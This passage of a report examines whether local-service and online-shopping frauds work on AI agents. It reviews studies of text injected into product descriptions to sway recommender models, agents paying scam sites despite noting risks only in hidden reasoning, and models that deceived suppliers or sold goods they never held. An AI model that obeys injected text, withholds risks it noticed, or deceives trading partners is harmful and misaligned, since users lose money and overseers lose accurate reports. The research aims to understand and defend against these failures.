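OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released successors to all of their models in these tests, so some of the numbers are surely out of date. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference switched from the bottom row to the top as soon as Google replaced a preview version with the official release.

In the shopping tests, the latest models almost never broke an explicit instruction, such as to stay within a budget, while older models did so more often. The latest models still made odd mistakes when the user gave no instructions. When one of several otherwise identical products was rated 0.1 stars higher than the rest, Claude Sonnet 4 picked a lower-rated one 29% of the time.

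SIREN comes closest to repeating the manipulation tests on a newer model, Sonnet 5. The model mostly resisted instructions, as Sonnet 4.5 had in the simulated market. But resisting instructions from web pages doesn't help a model tell whether a locksmith's licence exists, and false claims in visible text put the promoted business first in four of six trials.

The results for small, older models may also stay relevant longer than their age suggests. Ranking a long list with the best available model is slow and expensive, so a company may well use a cheaper model to shorten the list before a stronger one makes the final choice.

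### Whether real platforms would filter the text out

Most of these experiments give the doctored description directly to the model. A real platform first has to retrieve it from a huge index and rank it high enough to reach the model, so the experiments may exaggerate the danger. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by the four researchers who ran the ranker study, tested this objection by running seven published attacks through a more realistic system, using Amazon product data. A search program retrieved ten products, a language model reordered them and kept the best five, and the model then recommended three. The attacker's product originally ranked tenth, so it would not have been recommended without an attack.

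The chance of success is the product of three probabilities: that the system retrieves the doctored description, that it then makes the top five, and that the model finally recommends it. The following figures, derived from the study's results for a search program that matches text by meaning, show where the attacks failed:

| Attack | Retrieved | In the top five, if retrieved | Recommended, if in the top five | Overall |
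|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 68% | 38% | 69% | 17.5% |
| Repeated attempts with feedback | 87% | 52% | 90% | 41% |
| Model-written text in the style of a review | 95% | 65% | 76% | 47% |
| Model-written text in the style of an argument | 98.5% | 74% | 81% | 59% |

The objection holds for the fixed instruction, which succeeded 46% of the time when the researchers skipped retrieval but only 17.5% of the time in the full system, because the added text made the description a poorer match for the customer's search. Optimised gibberish succeeded less than 3% of the time with or without retrieval, so the filtering explains little of its failure.

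The argument-style attack, which used fluent text, did slightly better in the full system because its text stayed close to the customer's query, which helped the system find the product. Three ready-made filters missed almost all of both kinds of model-written text. A filter that Yin and colleagues trained on examples of the same attacks caught nearly all of them, and other teams are developing screening tools such as SCI-Defense.

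This test may overstate how well the attacks would work elsewhere. The researchers used only one model, Qwen3-8B, partly because they knew it was easy to manipulate. They also left out reviews, brand reputation and sales history, which real shops use and which a seller can't change by editing a description. As in most of these studies, only one vendor edited its text at a time. Caville and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which the gains from rewriting could shrink once several competitors did it.

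Filtering by retrieval probably protects someone hiring a tradesman less than someone buying a phone case. Retrieval tests whether a description matches the search, not whether it is honest, so a fake locksmith with the right category and an invented address nearby matches perfectly. A small town may also have only five or six locksmiths, in which case nearly all of them will reach the model whatever their descriptions contain.

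The studies may understate the problem because they give the attacker only one of the candidates the agent chooses from. Premium Home Service allegedly ran thousands of invented companies. If one operator owns five of the ten locksmiths an agent considers, he will get half the jobs when the agent chooses at random, even if he has written nothing to sway it.

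## AI agents that phone businesses for quotes

An agent that can't trust what a locksmith has written about himself can phone him for a quote. A quote given on the day of the job should be better evidence than an old web page. But the agent usually takes the phone number from the same listing as its other information about the locksmith, and whoever answers may have good reason to lie.

### How Google's calls work

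To have Google check prices, users run an ordinary local search, tap a button labelled "Have AI check pricing", and fill in a form about the job and when they need it done. PYMNTS's *Google Adds AI-Powered Local Business Calling to Search* reported that users pick from preset options and check a summary of the request before submitting it. Google's software then phones several nearby firms, and Google emails users the firms' prices and availability about 30 minutes later. Users can choose a text message instead, according to Retail Insider's *When the first customer to call your business is an AI Assistant* (2026).

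A Google spokesperson said in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Can Now Call Local Businesses Using AI* (2025) that Google's calling software selects firms by their normal local search ranking and calls only those that match the user's criteria. In a forum thread for search marketers started by LadyGrapeAlliance23, one member who tried the feature found that the three firms at the top of Google's email were not the three on the map. The firms on the map may not have answered the phone.

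On each call, the software identifies itself as an automated service from Google and says that Google is recording the call. It passes on details from the form, which may include the user's name. If it can't reach anyone, Google emails the user a list of firms that might do the work, so the user may receive recommendations for firms that nobody has spoken to.

Google offers price checks in English to signed-in adults in the US. Its help page for business owners lists Indiana, Louisiana, Minnesota, Montana and Nebraska as excluded. Owners can opt out during a call or by changing a setting in their Business Profile. Google also avoids calling late at night, so the calls suit jobs that can wait until morning better than emergencies such as a midnight lockout. Customers can still be overcharged for jobs that aren't urgent, as the Glasgow student was when he paid five times his quote for lock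 work that could have waited.

After a price check, the user reads the quotes and must contact a firm herself to book. Google's software also phones businesses to book appointments. According to Google's instructions, the user requests one by giving the service, the date and time, and verified contact details. If the price doesn't come up on the call, the customer has an appointment but no quote, so a bait-and-switch operator doesn't need to give a false one.

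Ask Maps' appointment feature, added in November 2026, looks for free slots online and by phone, according to Newsroom America. A search for a particular hour favours firms with a slot open then, and a broker who subcontracts every job can always claim to have one.

### What a call proves

A successful call shows that somebody answers the number and will quote a price, which weeds out dead numbers and firms that don't do the job. It doesn't show who answered, whether they have a licence, where they are, or what the final bill will be. The agent can ask about all of these, but the answers are just more claims from the same person. Asking helps mainly when the agent can check the answer elsewhere, for example by looking up a licence number in a state register.

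Besides calling for quotes, Google phones businesses to confirm details such as opening hours. It marks any resulting change to a business's profile as pending during a review that can take up to five business days. A user who asks for quotes gets them in half an hour, which leaves no time for a similar review.

A call centre posing as a local locksmith would do very well on these calls. The software gives a ZIP code and asks whether someone can come, and the dispatcher says yes, as he would for any ZIP code. He always picks up and has a low price ready. Retail Insider advises honest owners to answer quickly and give a real price range, because vague replies count against them in the summary the customer sees. This is sensible, but bait-and-switch call centres have been answering quickly and quoting low prices for years. A locksmith who says that the price depends on the lock may give the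 most honest answer of the businesses called and still look like the worst choice.

A planted airline number is a different problem, because the caller wants a company she already knows. Google's local price checks wouldn't cover this, but an earlier Google tool did phone airlines. Localogy's *Google Offers to Call Local Businesses For You (Again)* describes how it worked through the phone menus and alerted the user when a person came on the line. A tool like that would seem to work unusually well with a planted number, because fraudsters don't keep callers waiting. The user would then join the call believing she had reached the airline. The agent would learn almost nothing from the call itself, but it could compare the number with the one on the airline's own website before dialling.

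Sometimes another AI system answers the call. *Have AI Get Prices* (Fisher, 2026) includes the transcript of a call in which Google's software asked a plumbing firm about a burst outdoor pipe in Villanova, Pennsylvania. The firm's virtual assistant twice asked for the customer's name and address, but Google's software had only the town and ZIP code. The assistant offered slots that afternoon and the next day. When asked for a rough estimate, it gave a diagnostic fee of $69, or $39 for members, and said a technician would price the repair after seeing it. The call involved no dishonesty, but the customer still didn't learn what the repair would cost.

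The assistant's answers don't show that a plumber exists, either. This assistant presumably read from a real calendar, but a fraudster could run the same kind of software with an invented calendar, and would no longer need to pay dispatchers to answer calls for his fake firms. Fisher, whose agency sells local search services, writes that Google compares the answers it gets by phone with the firm's profile. If so, a fake firm should pass easily, because the same person wrote the profile and controls the assistant's answers.

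Google could learn more by comparing its calls than by examining each one alone. If the same voice or script answers for forty supposedly local locksmiths, they are probably not forty separate businesses. Google already has recordings of the calls, though the only reason it gives for recording them is quality assurance.

### The odds of a fake among five firms

Suppose that an agent phones five locksmiths and that each is fake with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

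probability of at least one fake = 1 − (1 − p)⁵

In Google's records from 2014 and 2015, fakes received 11.1% of US locksmith impressions and made up 42.7% of the listings. For illustration, these shares give a chance of at least one fake among the five businesses of about 44% based on impressions and about 94% based on listings. Google calls highly ranked firms, so its users' risk should be closer to the lower figure.

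The independence assumption is also doubtful, because fakes cluster in certain places and one operator may own several. For the same average share of fakes, clustering makes it less likely that a customer's five firms include any fakes, but more likely that most of them are fake.

Fake firms may also make up a larger share of the firms that answer than of the firms the agent calls. An honest locksmith is often busy with a job and may miss the call. He may also suspect a scam and hang up. Google's *Help protect against fraudulent calls* tells owners to hang up on people who pretend to be from Google, and some owners surely hang up on real calls from Google too. If fake firms answer 95% of the time and honest ones 60%, which are both guesses, the share of fakes rises from 11.1% of the firms called to about 16.5% of those that answer. The chance of at least one fake among five quotes rises from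 44% to 59%.

Even if 42.7% of locksmiths are fake, all five that the agent calls will be fake only 1.4% of the time, so it will nearly always have at least one quote from a real locksmith. Whether it chooses such a quote depends on its rule for comparing them.

### Which quote to accept

Suppose the five firms quote for opening a door and replacing the lock. Firms A, B, C and D are honest: they quote $120, $135, $150 and $170 and charge those amounts. Firm E is a bait-and-switch operation that bills $450 whatever it quoted on the phone. These figures are invented.

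The agent could follow one of three rules:

- Take the lowest quote.
- Discard any quote below half the median, then take the lowest that remains.
- Ask each firm for a binding total that includes parts, labour and tax, drop the firms that refuse, then take the lowest total.

In this example, A and C will commit to fixed totals of $160 and $170, which are higher than their quotes to allow for a difficult lock. B and D won't commit to a total before they see the door. The table shows what the customer finally pays.

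| Rule | E quotes $49 and won't commit | E quotes $110 and won't commit | E quotes $110 and falsely commits to $130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the lowest | $450 | $450 | $450 |
| Discard outliers | $120 | $450 | $450 |
| Require a binding total | $160 | $160 | $450 |

An agent that takes the lowest quote favours the firms most willing to misquote. Getting more quotes normally helps a buyer, but only if sellers have to honour them. If fake firms always quote less than honest ones, each extra quote raises the chance of hiring a fake. A customer who phones one locksmith at random would have an 11.1% chance of hiring a fake, while an agent that takes the lowest quote would have a 44% chance with five quotes and a 69% chance with ten.

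Discarding outliers removes the $49 quote, which is below the cut-off of $67.50 (half the $135 median), but keeps the $110 quote. An operator can beat this rule just by quoting close to the market price, as Dependable's dispatchers allegedly did.

The outlier rule also fails when the fakes outnumber the honest firms. If three fake firms quote $49, $55 and $59 and two honest ones quote $120 and $150, the median is $59 and the agent discards nothing. If the rule also removed quotes above twice the median, it would discard both honest firms. Assuming the firms are independent, the chance that at least three of the five are fake is about 1% when 11.1% of firms are fake and 37% when 42.7% are. The rule therefore becomes less reliable as fakes become more common, which is when customers need it most. It can also discard an honest firm whose quote covers something different, such as a $39 call-out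 fee when the other firms quoted a total.

Requiring a binding total costs the customer $40 more than discarding outliers when E quotes $49, but it also catches the $110 quote. It is the best of these rules, but it works only if the total can be enforced. E can promise $130 as easily as it quoted $110, and the promise is worth little unless the customer controls the payment or knows whom to pursue afterwards. The rule also excludes honest firms that won't price a job they haven't seen, like the Villanova plumber. In trades where most honest firms refuse to do so, a dishonest firm may be the only one left. The rule would probably work better for a standard front door than for a burst pipe.

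Google's tool doesn't appear to use this rule. In Fisher's transcript, it asked for "a rough estimate". If users still have to pick from preset options, they may not be able to ask for a firmer quote.

### Experiments with dishonest sellers

No published experiment appears to have tested an AI agent on a phone call with a fraudulent tradesperson. Researchers have tested agents against dishonest sellers in text, mostly with AI models on both sides.

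In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba haggle over cheap groceries such as rice and tinned tuna. Each side had a private limit, the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept. In the condition closest to hiring a locksmith, the seller knew both limits and the buyer knew only a range for the seller's limit. Another model rated the seller's honesty from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. Sellers averaged between 1.04 and 1.25, depending on the model. Buyers scored slightly on the trusting side of a similar scale.

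Yet buyers captured 58% to 70% of the gain from a deal, which is the gap between the two sides' limits. Game theory predicts that the better-informed side should get more, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that the informed side tended to give ground towards the other's opening offers.

This result is less comforting for someone hiring a locksmith. In the experiment, everyone knew what a kilogram of rice was, and the buyer paid the price the agents agreed on. A bait-and-switch operator can agree to a low price on the phone because he doesn't intend to honour it. The researchers also trained some agents to maximise their profits, which made them stronger bargainers and less honest. A business that tuned its AI receptionist for revenue might unintentionally get the same result. In *EvoEmo* (2025), seller agents optimised for price similarly turned to tactics such as inventing another interested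 buyer.

Hidden defects seem harder for agents to handle. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in one pairing of models, buyers of a used car with a concealed transmission fault walked away in about 8% of trials. That rose to 41% when a monitor that could read the seller's private reasoning warned them, but an agent phoning a locksmith has no such monitor.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Some of the suppliers it deals with are fraudulent. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* lists falling for scam suppliers among the failures of Claude Opus 4.8, which earned much less than earlier Opus and Sonnet models. So a newer model isn't necessarily harder to cheat. But the final balance reflects every business decision over the year, so it doesn't show how much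 the model lost to fraud.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models also deceived the suppliers in this simulation. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. An agent told to find the cheapest plumber might likewise invent a rival quote to push down an honest one, and a bait-and-switch dispatcher would match the invented price.

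## Whether these frauds work on AI agents

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a dishonest locksmith cheats an AI agent on a real job. The claim that these frauds carry over to agents therefore rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Agents draw on the sources that fraudsters already manipulate.
2. Agents rely on signals that fraudsters can forge.
3. Agents miss signs of fraud while they carry out a task.
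4. Agents commit their users before anyone notices the fraud.
5. One successful deception reaches many users, because many agents share a model and an index.

If the first four premises are all true, a fraudster can cheat someone through her agent. The fifth is about scale, and a fraud could work without it. Each premise is plausible, but holds much better for some frauds than others.

### Shared sources and forged signals

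Agents fairly clearly use sources that fraudsters manipulate. Google's calling tool finds businesses through the ordinary local ranking, and chatbots have repeated fake airline phone numbers planted on the web. Fraudsters can also use advertisements. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents a sponsored Google result for a television on wheels that led to a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI. According to Google's AI Overview, ALDI doesn't sell such a television, but an agent that followed the top result would have ended up in the fake shop. The case that agents use manipulated sources is weaker for those that buy only from a closed catalogue, where a platform has already decided who may sell.

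Whether agents trust a forged signal seems to depend on where it appears. In the mock shop experiment, even a slightly higher star rating made agents much more likely to pick a product. Praise on a seller's own page may do much less. Wu and colleagues rebuilt hundreds of reported scam sites and tested agents on them, then removed the fabricated reviews, security seals and team pages from some sites and ran the agents again. The share of agents that fell for the scam rose by 5 percentage points, though that could be chance. It should have fallen if the fakes had been winning the agents' trust.

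*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a simulated second-hand market where AI agents trade with each other. Some agents claimed reputations that the market's records didn't support. Across three markets, each lasting a simulated month, 282 such claims reached other traders, and no trader acted on any of them. This may be because the agents could look up each other's profiles.

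Agents probably discount what sellers write about themselves, so a fraudster has to get forgeries into a rating system or onto someone else's website. This takes more work than self-praise, but people who buy fake reviews and plant fraudulent phone numbers already do it.

### Agents on 363 scam websites

The best evidence that agents miss signs of fraud comes from ScamWorld. Wu and colleagues collected 88,009 web addresses that people had reported as scams and recovered as many complete pages as they could. They chose 363 of the recovered sites, in 26 languages, including fake shops, rental listings, investment schemes and job offers. They rebuilt each one so that an agent could use it without sending anyone real money. They rebuilt 53 legitimate sites in the same way, to identify any agent that avoided scams only by refusing everything.

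A fake shop may look normal until the goods fail to arrive, and no agent could detect that in advance. The researchers therefore ensured that every scam site showed a sign of fraud before the final step. One rental site, for example, asked for a $150 deposit to be paid to a private individual and said it wouldn't count towards the rent. About half of the original pages already had at least a partial sign of this kind, and the researchers added one to the rest.

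Each agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as booking the rental. Wu and colleagues counted it as deceived if it took the final step, usually a payment, whatever it told the user afterwards. The website's log recorded that step, so the deception rate doesn't depend on interpreting the agent's words. In separate runs, the researchers asked the same agents to look around each site and judge whether it was legitimate or a scam.

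| Model | Deceived during the task | Stopped and warned the user | Recognised the scam when asked | Legitimate sites called scams when asked | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% | 96% |
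| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% | 100% |

Overall, the agents fell for the scam in 492 of 2,262 attempts, or 22%. When asked directly, they identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. The models that were best at recognising scams weren't the best at avoiding them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% when asked but fell for scams most often, while Claude Haiku 5.5 recognised the fewest but tied for the second-lowest rate of falling for them.

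The direct question somewhat overstates the agents' skill, because it tells them what to look for and because some kinds of fake seal and review appeared only on the scam sites. In a closer check, the agents pointed to a fake trust signal on nearly all of the scam sites they were asked about, but explained how the scam worked on only a third to a half of them. Still, they wrongly accused at most 9% of the legitimate sites, so they weren't just calling everything a scam. The password company 1Password reports the same gap between judging and acting. According to Help Net Security's *1Password open sources a benchmark to stop AI agents from leaking credentials*, models that can identify a phishing page when asked may still carry out the scam when working as agents with access to email and passwords.

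### Agents that noted a risk and went on

In 45% of the cases where an agent fell for the scam, it had already mentioned a specific risk on that site. The agent booking the rental questioned the deposit to a private owner and then paid it. Another agent wrote that a site required 200 roubles before it would release a 100-rouble bonus, and then paid the 200 roubles.

Agents that raised a concern but continued usually cited the user's request as their reason. Some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees. Other agents took the same kind of request as a reason to stop because the user had never agreed to the website's terms. On 105 tasks, different models raised the same main concern but made opposite decisions about whether to continue.

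This matters for bait-and-switch scams. A tenant who tells her agent to spend up to £150 on a locksmith hopes to pay less. An agent that takes this as permission to spend the full £150 might accept a £39 call-out fee plus £110 of extras that nobody had mentioned. ScamWorld didn't test this and covers only websites, but the reasoning would be the same.

The agents also checked very little. After the warning sign first appeared, the deceived agents typically took two more actions before the final step. Only 13 of the 492 opened a page with terms, reviews, contact details or information about the company.

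### Payments and passwords

Wu and colleagues found that agents went ahead in 28% of the scam cases involving a payment, but in only 2% of those involving passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. One likely reason is that developers have trained models heavily against phishing, while paying a stranger is a normal part of shopping. The 28% figure matters more for the frauds in this report, because someone posing as a plumber, for example, is after money rather than passwords.

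Other researchers found agents far less careful with personal data. In *I Strongly Suspect This Website Is a Scam*, Roy, Halder and colleagues (2026) built 91 scam sites and sent agents to them with a user's details. Without privacy guidance, the four models submitted critical data, such as a social security number, card number or password, in 54% to 93% of sessions. Even under the strictest instructions, agents that had called the site suspicious submitted such data 35.9% of the time.

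The tests differ too much to show which figure is closer to the truth. Roy and colleagues used older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which leaked data in 54.5% of sessions. In ScamWorld, its successor Haiku 5.5 fell for 8% of the credential phishing scams. The lower rate could reflect better training, but Roy and colleagues also put prompt injections on some of their sites. *Web Agents Leak Sensitive Data on Simple Scalable Websites* describes a test of twelve recent models on malicious sites without prompt injections. Even some frontier agents told not to share sensitive data did so. ScamWorld's 2% may therefore be too optimistic. In both large studies, agents often went ahead despite their own suspicions.

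### What ScamWorld leaves out

The agents in ScamWorld started on the scam site, so the test doesn't measure whether they would have found or chosen it. An agent that searches well might never visit most of these sites, and one that follows advertisements might visit them often.

Most of the tested models are also the smaller, cheaper ones in their makers' ranges. Bigger models may well do better, but this isn't certain. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on dark patterns, which are design tricks such as a pre-ticked box for an unwanted extra, and found that the tricks worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. The smaller models matter in any case, because companies that serve a billion people have a strong reason to use cheap ones.

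Suspecting that the money wasn't real doesn't seem to have made the agents much more careless. Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated that it was in a test in 70% of its attempts, but leaving out all attempts in which a model speculated this changed no model's rate by more than 8 percentage points. Telling three of the agents that their payments were real and irreversible also hardly changed the results.

### Whether people would do better

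A 22% deception rate is bad news only if users would do better on their own. Wu and colleagues didn't test people on the same sites, so nobody knows whether users would. There is also no human baseline for choosing between real and fake locksmiths.

The nearest comparisons come from dark patterns, and they conflict:

| Test | People who fell for the trick | Agents that fell for it |
|---|---|---|
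| *SusBench* | 32.5% | 32% to 38% |
| *DECEPTICON* | 31% to 33% | over 70% |

*SusBench* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added tricks to real shopping and booking sites and compared five agents with 29 people. Cuvin and colleagues tested 200 people. People did about equally well in both studies, so the results differ in how well the agents did. The studies used different tricks, tasks and agent software, any of which might explain the difference. The people in *SusBench* were also young, well educated and used to shopping online, so older customers might have done worse than the agents.

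Neither people nor AI agents are very good at asking about costs that a seller doesn't volunteer, such as a call-out fee. In *SusBench*, some pages showed an extra charge only if the shopper clicked a line of text. People missed the charge 82% of the time, and the agents missed it 85% to 92% of the time.

People are fairly good at spotting fake websites when asked to look for them. Kelley, Hurley-Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Analytical reasoning reduces internet fraud susceptibility*, showed 299 British adults real and fake versions of six well-known websites. Participants rated the fakes 5.5 on average and the real sites 2.8, on a scale from 1 (definitely real) to 7 (definitely fake). This task resembles the direct question in ScamWorld, where agents also did well. The study didn't measure how many of these people would have paid a fake site while busy with something else.

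Fraud reports can't reliably show whether people, like the agents, fall for requests for payment more often than requests for passwords. In BBB Institute's *2025 BBB Scam Tracker Risk Report* (2026), which draws on reports to a North American consumer organisation, 89.3% of reports about online purchase scams involved a loss, compared with 69.1% for home improvement scams and 6.6% for phishing. People seem to show the same pattern as the agents, but much of it comes from who files a report. Someone who spots a phishing email may report it without having lost anything, while someone at a fake shop often learns of the fraud only after paying.

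### Committing the user too early

An agent does the most harm if it commits the user before she can notice the fraud, which in an online shop means paying. Some products, such as OpenAI's Dots, ask the user to approve each purchase. This should help if she sees the risks the agent noted, but in ScamWorld she often wouldn't have. Of the 220 attempts in which an agent noted a specific risk but was still deceived, the risk appeared only in the model's reasoning in 164, and not in any of its responses.

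With a locksmith, the agent commits the user to much less because it only books a visit. She can still refuse the work at the door, although that is hard. The premise is therefore strong for fake shops and deposits, but weaker for trades that take payment at the door.

BazaarBench tested how often bad deals go through in markets of AI agents, though its results don't necessarily show that agents accept such deals on a large scale. Wang and colleagues ran three markets of 100 agents each, with goods sampled from eBay. They let five models in turn control 20 of the agents for another simulated week, under different instructions. With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of the deals these agents agreed to as sellers went through even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than stated. When the researchers told the agents to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33.4%. It reached 55.5%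 for GPT-5.4, but only 16.2% for the newer GPT-5.5.

These figures are better evidence of dishonest selling than of careless buying. A buyer's agent could inspect an item before confirming the deal, but the inspection returned the quality recorded in the listing, not the item's true condition. Buyers had inspected the item in 356 of the 370 bad deals made under the instructions to exploit others. Wang and colleagues calculated that only 14 would have gone through if inspection had worked as it would in real life and buyers had refused what they found. The simulation suggests that an ordinary person could tell an agent to sell things he doesn't own, and that several models would do it. Average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly from goods that the sellers had never held.

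Some agents, including buyers, made the less excusable mistake of confirming deals before a meeting or delivery had taken place. In the market run by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 321 early confirmations by buyers or sellers went through in a month, compared with 88 for GPT-5.5 and 49 for GPT-5.4-mini. If a marketplace holds a buyer's money until delivery, an agent that confirms early gives up that protection.

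### When one trick works on every agent

The last premise is that a single deception can reach many users. People in a town already see much the same locksmiths on Google because they share a search index. Agents running on the same model may also react to a suspicious website in nearly the same way, whereas people's reactions would vary.

Different models also tend to fail on the same sites. If the six models in ScamWorld had failed independently, the chance that one site deceived all of them would be the product of their deception rates:

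0.11 × 0.18 × 0.18 × 0.23 × 0.26 × 0.35 ≈ 0.00007

If each model's failures were independent of the others', about 0.03 of the 363 sites, far less than one site, would be expected to deceive all six models, but 13 did. Another 186 sites deceived none, compared with an expected 80 or so. The hardest sites to detect looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. Because the models tend to be deceived by the same sites, switching to another company's agent gives less protection than the average rates suggest. Bansal and colleagues found a different shared bias in their simulated market, where every model strongly favoured the first offer it received.

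Correlated failure helps a fraudster who can test his fake shops before launching one. Suppose 10,000 people use agents that each have a 20% chance of being fooled by any given fake shop. If the agents fail independently, a shop that reaches all of them cheats about 2,000 people. If they all behave identically, one shop in five cheats all 10,000 and the rest cheat nobody, so the average is still 2,000 if the fraudster picks a shop without testing it. But he can open an account with the same agent and test ten different shops, which gives him an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of finding at least one that works on everybody.

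Real agents fall between these extremes because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. But in the SIREN experiment, edits that had succeeded once worked again more than half the time, so testing would still be worthwhile.

The scale also depends on the fraud. One planted airline phone number can reach callers anywhere, and a fake shop can take any number of orders. But a fake locksmith listing in Leeds attracts only local customers, and the gang behind it has a limited number of workers to send out. To reach more victims, the gang needs more listings and more workers, with or without AI agents.

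### Why agents might be harder to cheat

The case that agents can resist these frauds is stronger than these failures may suggest. Even the worst model in ScamWorld avoided about two-thirds of the scams. An agent can also do several things that a locked-out tenant can't.

Locksmith fraud depends on hurrying the victim, and AI agents have an advantage here because urgency doesn't seem to affect them. Roy and colleagues built pairs of scam sites that differed only in whether they used urgency, such as a countdown timer, and found no detectable effect on the agents. People do worse under time pressure. In *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025) asked people to judge whether short scenarios were legitimate. Time pressure made them more likely to fall for scams that threatened a loss, but not for those that promised a gain. Kelley and colleagues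 also found that hurried people were worse at telling real websites from fake ones.

But an agent may still respond to its user's hurry. Wang and colleagues gave some agents deadlines and targets for completing deals. In 19% of these agents' completed purchases, up from 14%, the seller had misdescribed the item, never held it or promised it to someone else. Most of these sellers had promised one item to two buyers, and some were under the same deadlines, so the buyers may not have become less careful. The result is only weak evidence that a request like "find me someone in the next twenty minutes" could make an agent less careful. Bait-and-switch also puts the most pressure on the customer at the door, where she has to deal with it herself.

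An agent could also look up every locksmith on its list in a state licence register in seconds, which few people do when they need a locksmith at midnight. Where a register exists, this would expose many invented firms. But agents don't seem to make such checks unless required to. Wu and colleagues told two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash, that they could consult other websites, and gave them a search engine and services for checking websites. Neither model used these tools in 100 attempts. A developer could fix this by making the check compulsory, so the objection may hold for future agents even though it doesn't for these two.

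Agents are also good at comparing many vendors. When Bansal and colleagues gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash made choices close to the best possible. Even with an imperfect search, most of the agents did better than they would have by picking the cheapest business without checking its amenities. However, the businesses in that market charged the agreed price, unlike bait-and-switch firms.

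Finally, agents could share reports of fraud immediately. If a locksmith overcharges one customer, her agent could warn everyone else who uses the same system before he reaches his next job. Browsers already share lists of dangerous sites, but Wu and colleagues cite research in which Google Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days. Customers would also have to tell their agents about any final bill the agents don't see. And whoever runs the system would have to stop fraudsters from filing false reports against honest rivals.

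Developers could build most of these advantages into an agent, but the tests measured what agents do by default. That gap may close quickly, since adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request sharply reduced deception in ScamWorld. Current agents seem likely to fall for a fair number of well-made fake shops. The argument is still plausible for locksmiths and repair firms, but nobody has tested it directly.

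### Why two published rates can't simply be multiplied

In Podqi's test, chatbots recommended a risky shop in about 5% of their answers. In ScamWorld, agents fell for 22% of the scams. It is tempting to multiply these and conclude that about 1.1% of AI shopping trips end in fraud. The calculation should really be:

P(cheated) = P(risky shop recommended) × P(agent opens it, once recommended) × P(agent pays, once it has opened that shop)

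Podqi's figure is a rough estimate of the first term, based on questions that were probably harder than most. Nobody has measured the second term, and an answer may list several safe shops beside the risky one. The third term has to describe the shops that chatbots recommend, but ScamWorld's 22% is an average over deliberately varied scams, including fake jobs and loans.

That difference could change the result a lot. The hardest fifth of ScamWorld's sites accounted for 67% of the successful deceptions, so agents fell for those sites about 73% of the time and for the rest about 9%. Even assuming the agent always opens the risky shop, the result would be 3.7% if chatbots recommend only the most convincing fakes and 0.45% if they recommend only the others. Chatbots seem more likely to recommend the convincing fakes, since a model that misses the problem when recommending a shop may well miss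 it again at the checkout.

Other differences could make the true rate lower or higher. Podqi's risky sites included abandoned web addresses that couldn't take anyone's money, which would make the true rate lower. ScamWorld's sites all displayed a warning sign that a real fake shop may not have, which would make the true rate higher. A proper estimate would require testing the same agent from search to payment.

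### How each fraud changes

The table sets out how well each fraud carries over to agents.

| Fraud | What carries over unchanged | What weakens | What is new | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake listings | Agents search the same maps as people | An agent could check every firm against a licence register, where one exists | An agent that gathers a long list loses some of the protection of Google's ranking | Good that fakes exist, though the best count is from 2014–2015; no direct test on booking agents |
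| Bait-and-switch | The price rises at the door, where the customer is alone | An agent can calmly ask every firm for a full written price | Choosing the lowest quote favours firms that misquote | Strong for people; for agents, only simulated bargaining |
| Fake reviews | Higher ratings win customers | Agents seem to discount sellers' boasts about themselves | A fraudster can test his forgeries on the model his victims use | Strong in experiments; no measurements from real purchases |
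| Planted phone numbers | The caller trusts the number because she trusts the company | An agent could compare the number with the company's own website | An agent may dial the number without the user ever seeing where it came from | Strong that it happens; weak on how often and how much people lose |
| Fake shops | The shop takes the money and sends nothing | Agents stop at most sites that display a warning sign | Some agents note the risk and pay anyway, treating the request as permission | The best direct evidence, but mostly on smaller models and simulated sites |
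| Sites that steal passwords or card details | The site imitates a trusted brand | Recent models often refuse | One agent may hold all of a user's details | Conflicting: 2% in one test and 54% to 93% in another |
| Instructions hidden in web pages | Almost nothing, since they don't work on people | Some newer models mostly resist them | The whole attack | Strong for older and smaller models; limited for the newest |

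## How platforms verify businesses and remove fakes

A fake listing can reach an AI agent only after a map or directory has published it. Platforms try to prevent that by verifying businesses before they appear, checking again when details change, and removing the fakes they find. Every check makes fraud slower or more expensive, but nearly all also burden honest businesses.

### Postcards, phone calls and videos

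To pass Google's old postcard check, a fraudster needed access to a mailbox, though it could be far from where the listing finally appeared. Mailboxes are cheap, but Huang and colleagues suspected that needing one still limited fraud, because fraudsters created far fewer fake listings on Google Maps than fake accounts on social networks such as Twitter, which didn't verify accounts by mail.

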